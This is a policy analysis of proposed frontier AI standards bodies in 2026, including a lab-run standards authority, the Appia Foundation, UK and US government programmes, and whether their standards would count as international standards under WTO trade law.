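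### A standards authority run by the labs

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test leading AI models before companies release them. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and investment firms. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

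Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

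The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This could be a big improvement, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves developers to choose their own tests. In the earlier example of a developer that asks its model 200 dangerous questions, the authority could write the questions and decide what counts as a pass. But the details come from anonymous sources, and Stan notes that nobody has explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

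Without government backing, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. A frontier developer could leave the new authority as soon as it failed a test, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

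### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, has set up the Appia Foundation to turn general AI standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation lists Arm, Ericsson, Google, Mastercard, Microsoft and Mitsubishi Electric among the members. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found Appia.

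Appia plans to write its specifications in modules, so that each company shows only what applies to its own part of a system. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* explains that a company can then pass its evidence to the companies that build on its work. For example, a model's developer would show once that the model meets the modules for models, and a company building a diagnostic assistant on that model would reuse the evidence instead of testing the model again.

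This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but it would also spread mistakes. If the modules for models required only a weak test for dangerous capabilities, thousands of products could rely on its result. Appia also starts from existing standards and frameworks, so it could inherit the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 unless its members fill them from other sources.

One such source might be OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they elicited its capabilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. An Appia module could turn this list into requirements. An assessor could then reject a report that left out the elicitation method, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would struggle to do.

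Appia has promised specifications but does not yet offer a certificate for frontier safety. According to the Linux Foundation, its members have not decided whether it will run certification schemes itself or just supply the criteria for them.

### Britain's programme on best practice

On 12 October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a programme to develop best practice with frontier developers and other experts. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the aim as practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The announcement followed the Prime Minister's promise in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

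AISI is particularly concerned with risks that emerge while a company is still developing a model. That focus makes sense after the summer's incidents, and it covers the research divisions that a developer can leave out of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That reliance could make it reluctant to recommend practices that companies would find expensive. But AISI has tested frontier models for three years, so it knows much more about what is practical than most standards committees do.

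On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British policy. It puts the definition of harms and acceptable risks first, and the lack of legal powers over access to models second. It also lists independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous activity. AISI's best practice might help with verification, but Parliament would have to provide the powers.

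### The American centre and its drafts

The US government's counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is still part of NIST. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

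NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. NIST and the centre have published several relevant drafts for comment:

- Misuse. The centre's predecessor issued a second draft of guidelines on deliberate misuse of foundation models and took comments until March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).
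- Automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on how to make such tests valid and reproducible.
- Evaluation in general. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) took comments until 6 October on evaluating AI across different uses.
- Uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, opened a draft for comments until 22 February 2027.

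The draft on uplift is probably the most important for catastrophic risk. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices was an attempt to measure it. SC 42's testing documents mostly cover tests of the AI system itself, so good guidance on uplift would fill a serious gap. But the guidance would come from only one government, and developers could ignore it.

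CAISSI must also "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", which will worry other governments, and guard against foreign rules that it considers burdensome and unnecessary for American technology. So if a country required a biological weapons test, as in the earlier example, CAISSI might write the best available guide to running the test while American officials opposed making it compulsory. The country could cite that guide in reply as evidence that such tests are useful.

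### OpenAI's proposal for national and international standards

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI proposed combining mandatory American rules, voluntary standards written by the labs and compatible standards in other countries. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the international part should cover how to measure capabilities, manage risk and preserve human control, and when developers must slow down or stop.

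The last of these, a shared rule on stopping, would go well beyond any SC 42 document. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer's own managers accept whatever risk remains, and a shared rule would take some of that choice away from them. But OpenAI has not said what result would trigger a stop, or who would decide that a developer had reached it.

Lehane wants the labs to start with standards for monitoring their own models, especially for behaviour that breaks the limits people have set. The requirements would apply to the few companies that develop the most capable models. Lehane argues that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead internationally. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* supports a leading role for the US government in setting these standards.

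OpenAI had already proposed an international body in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered aviation rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trade law would treat these models very differently from one another. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations agency that sets aviation rules, while the Basel Committee, which sets the best-known international rules for banks, has members from only 28 jurisdictions.

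The IAEA has about 180 members, but existing members must approve each new one. An AI agency with the same rule might fail the openness test, as the dolphin treaty body did in US–Tuna II. The agency's members could avoid this by letting any WTO member join automatically.

### What SC 42 is doing itself

SC 42's closest projects to frontier AI standards deal with generative AI but not specifically with frontier models: the draft on testing text systems, the amendment that adds generative AI to the vocabulary, and the China-led guidance on risks.

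These projects would make it easier to compare tests of different companies' chatbots, but would help less with agents that work unattended for days. An early project on incident reports could be more useful for agents, especially if it covered incidents during internal tests.

SC 42 may also be gaining the expertise it lacked. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards work in 2025, but OpenAI now lists SC 42 among the bodies it takes part in. The listing does not show how many people OpenAI sends or which documents they work on. Even a few engineers who have run dangerous capability tests could make a large difference to a working group that has none.

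### Applying the trade law tests

The TBT Agreement defines an international body by its membership, and the TBT Committee's six principles add expectations about transparency and consensus. The assessments below apply these criteria to each effort as it stood in late 2026.

| Effort | Is it a standardising body? | Is it open to all WTO members? | Is it transparent, with decisions by consensus? | Would its standards count? |
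|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | It would be, if it launches | Only three companies are behind the plan | No procedures reported | No |
| Appia Foundation | Probably, though it is new | Possibly, if every country's standards body can join on equal terms | Plans open specifications, which members write | Doubtful |
| AISI's programme | Not yet; it develops best practice | No, it is a British institute | Invites developers to take part | No |
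| CAISSI and NIST | Yes, at national level | No | Publish drafts for comment, but NIST decides | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | No | Depends on what governments create | Depends on what governments create | No |
| SC 42 | Yes, as part of ISO and IEC | Yes, through national bodies | Yes, with comments and national votes | Yes, if the text concerns a product or related process |

Appia is the hardest case. For trade law to recognise it, a national standards body from Kenya, for example, must be able to join and take part at every stage without discrimination, though it does not need a seat on every committee. High fees or permanent seats for the founders would weaken Appia's claim. Its standards would also need recognition beyond the companies that wrote them, and Appia has published too little for anyone to judge whether they would get it.

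Governments disagree about whether industry bodies can qualify as international standards bodies. The United States has long argued that any organisation that follows the six principles can write international standards, including private organisations such as ASTM International, which started as an American body for testing materials. The EU's law on standardisation recognises only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international bodies. That law does not bind a WTO panel, but it means that the EU would probably be less willing than the United States to accept Appia as an international standards body.

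Most of the leading experts in testing frontier models work outside the organisation with the clearest legal standing. SC 42 can give a text international status, but it took about three years to develop ISO/IEC 42001. The labs' authority could in principle change its tests every month, partly because it would not have to consult dozens of countries.

Not being recognised under trade law has some advantages. If the labs' authority published a weak test for biological risk, no exporting country could use Article 2.4 to argue that others must base their laws on it. A government that liked the test could still adopt it and defend its law on the merits, as Australia did with plain packaging. It would lose the TBT presumption but could cite the authority's research as technical evidence.

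### Fast-track adoption

JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, has long let outside texts skip the usual years of drafting and go straight to the enquiry vote. A participating country can propose an existing standard, and organisations approved by JTC 1 can submit their own specifications. The enquiry vote takes twelve weeks, so a good text could pass in well under a year, even with a final vote afterwards, if few countries wanted changes.

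Appia has an unusually short path to becoming an ISO/IEC standard because the Linux Foundation formed it under the Joint Development Foundation, which has used this route before. The Joint Development Foundation's specification for managing open-source licences became ISO/IEC 5230 in 2020, and its format for listing the components of software became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. But both had already been in use for years, and Appia is only starting.

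The other groups could submit their work through national bodies. ANSI could submit a finished NIST guide on uplift, and the British Standards Institution could submit AISI's best practice. The labs' authority would need either a country to sponsor its text or approval from JTC 1 to submit the text itself.

Fast-track proposals can still meet strong opposition. In December 2006, the industry body Ecma submitted a text of about 6,000 pages on Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for Word and Excel files. Only 53% of participating members supported it in the first vote in 2007, well short of the two-thirds required. It passed in 2008 after changes, and appeals by Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela failed. Critics complained that countries had too little time to examine such a long document and that Microsoft had too much influence.

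A test for biological weapons risk would be far shorter but could be just as divisive. China might object to a text from three American companies, and governments that suspect CAISI of seeking dominance might oppose one from NIST.

Fast adoption also doesn't guarantee fast revision. If SC 42 adopted an outside body's list of dangerous laboratory skills in 2027 and that body updated its list six months later, the international version would be out of date until the committee voted again. SC 42 could avoid this by referring to the latest edition of the outside list, but then the outside body could change an international standard without a vote, so many countries would want a say in that body first.

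### A frontier annex

SC 42 could also add an annex to ISO/IEC 23894 that names biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control as risks frontier developers should consider, much as the Berkeley profile does. This would largely solve the problem of teams overlooking these hazards, but it would not oblige anyone to run a test, since 23894 contains only guidance.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 could contain requirements, but SC 42 would have to word it carefully. The existing Annex A lets a company leave out a control if it can justify the omission. A frontier annex would need to be compulsory for companies that train the most capable models, but not apply to the hospitals and retailers that make up much of the standard's audience.

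A separate extension to ISO/IEC 42001 might be cleaner. In 2019, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27701, which added optional privacy requirements to their information security standard. A frontier extension could work the same way, with clauses on outside testing, elicitation and models that companies use only internally. Certifiers could audit 42001 and the extension together, though most would have to hire people who understand tests for dangerous capabilities.

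Either version could make 42001 clearly relevant to a law on biological testing, even on the narrow reading in the palm oil case. SC 42 might therefore do less harm by leaving out biological testing than by covering it badly.

### Drafts from the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed in 2024 that government institutes should help fill the gap. One of its models includes as many countries as possible, which it considers best for standards that benefit from broad participation, such as shared methods for interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system). That seems right for interpretability, because a country that learns how to inspect an AI system doesn't put others at risk. Broad participation is harder for biological tests, because the test questions themselves can be dangerous.

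The institutes have made some progress since then, including their network's best-practice document. Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI is the clearest case so far of their expertise reaching an ISO and IEC project. The network has also changed its emphasis. UK AISI notes that it was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

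Only national bodies vote in SC 42, so the network cannot submit a standard as a voting member. Its members could agree on a text and have their national bodies propose it together, with the support of ten governments, or nine if the EU took part only through its member states. They would still need to persuade countries outside the network, including China. It would help to publish drafts early and invite those countries to comment before the ballot.

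### Should the industry write its own rules?

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that the disagreement is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". A large lab could easily afford a test that costs $5 million per model, but the same test could stop a smaller rival from releasing anything, even if the rival's model were less dangerous.

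Lehane answers part of this objection by limiting the requirements to the few companies at the frontier. The labs could go further by basing the tests on what a model can do and giving outsiders a majority on the board. These measures would not remove the founders' advantage in expertise, but they would make it harder to use safety rules to keep out competitors.

Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled people and pay for computing. He is probably right, but the companies would then be funding the organisation that judges them. To limit this conflict of interest, the companies could pay into a central fund and the authority could choose the auditors without consulting the company being tested, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

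Critics also fear that a voluntary body will give governments an excuse to do nothing. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Lehane says industry standards would "complement—not replace" federal law. But the companies turned to self-regulation after the plan for federal oversight stalled, so their standards might be the only national ones for a while. OpenAI also wants a comprehensive federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. If Congress based that framework on weak industry standards, states would lose the power to require stricter ones.

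Industry bodies can nevertheless produce candid and useful work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include frontier developers, published a report describing its members' safeguards and the known limitations of each approach. A standards committee would struggle to get this information elsewhere. SC 42 could use it without letting the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

These objections would become more serious if ISO and IEC adopted an industry text. Governments can disregard a private standard, but an adopted one could count against them under Article 2.4 if they wanted stricter rules. National bodies should therefore examine an outside text most closely before the enquiry vote, including whether it states that its requirements are a minimum that governments may exceed. That statement would not bind a WTO panel, but it would make it harder for an exporting country to argue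 that a stricter law contradicts the standard.
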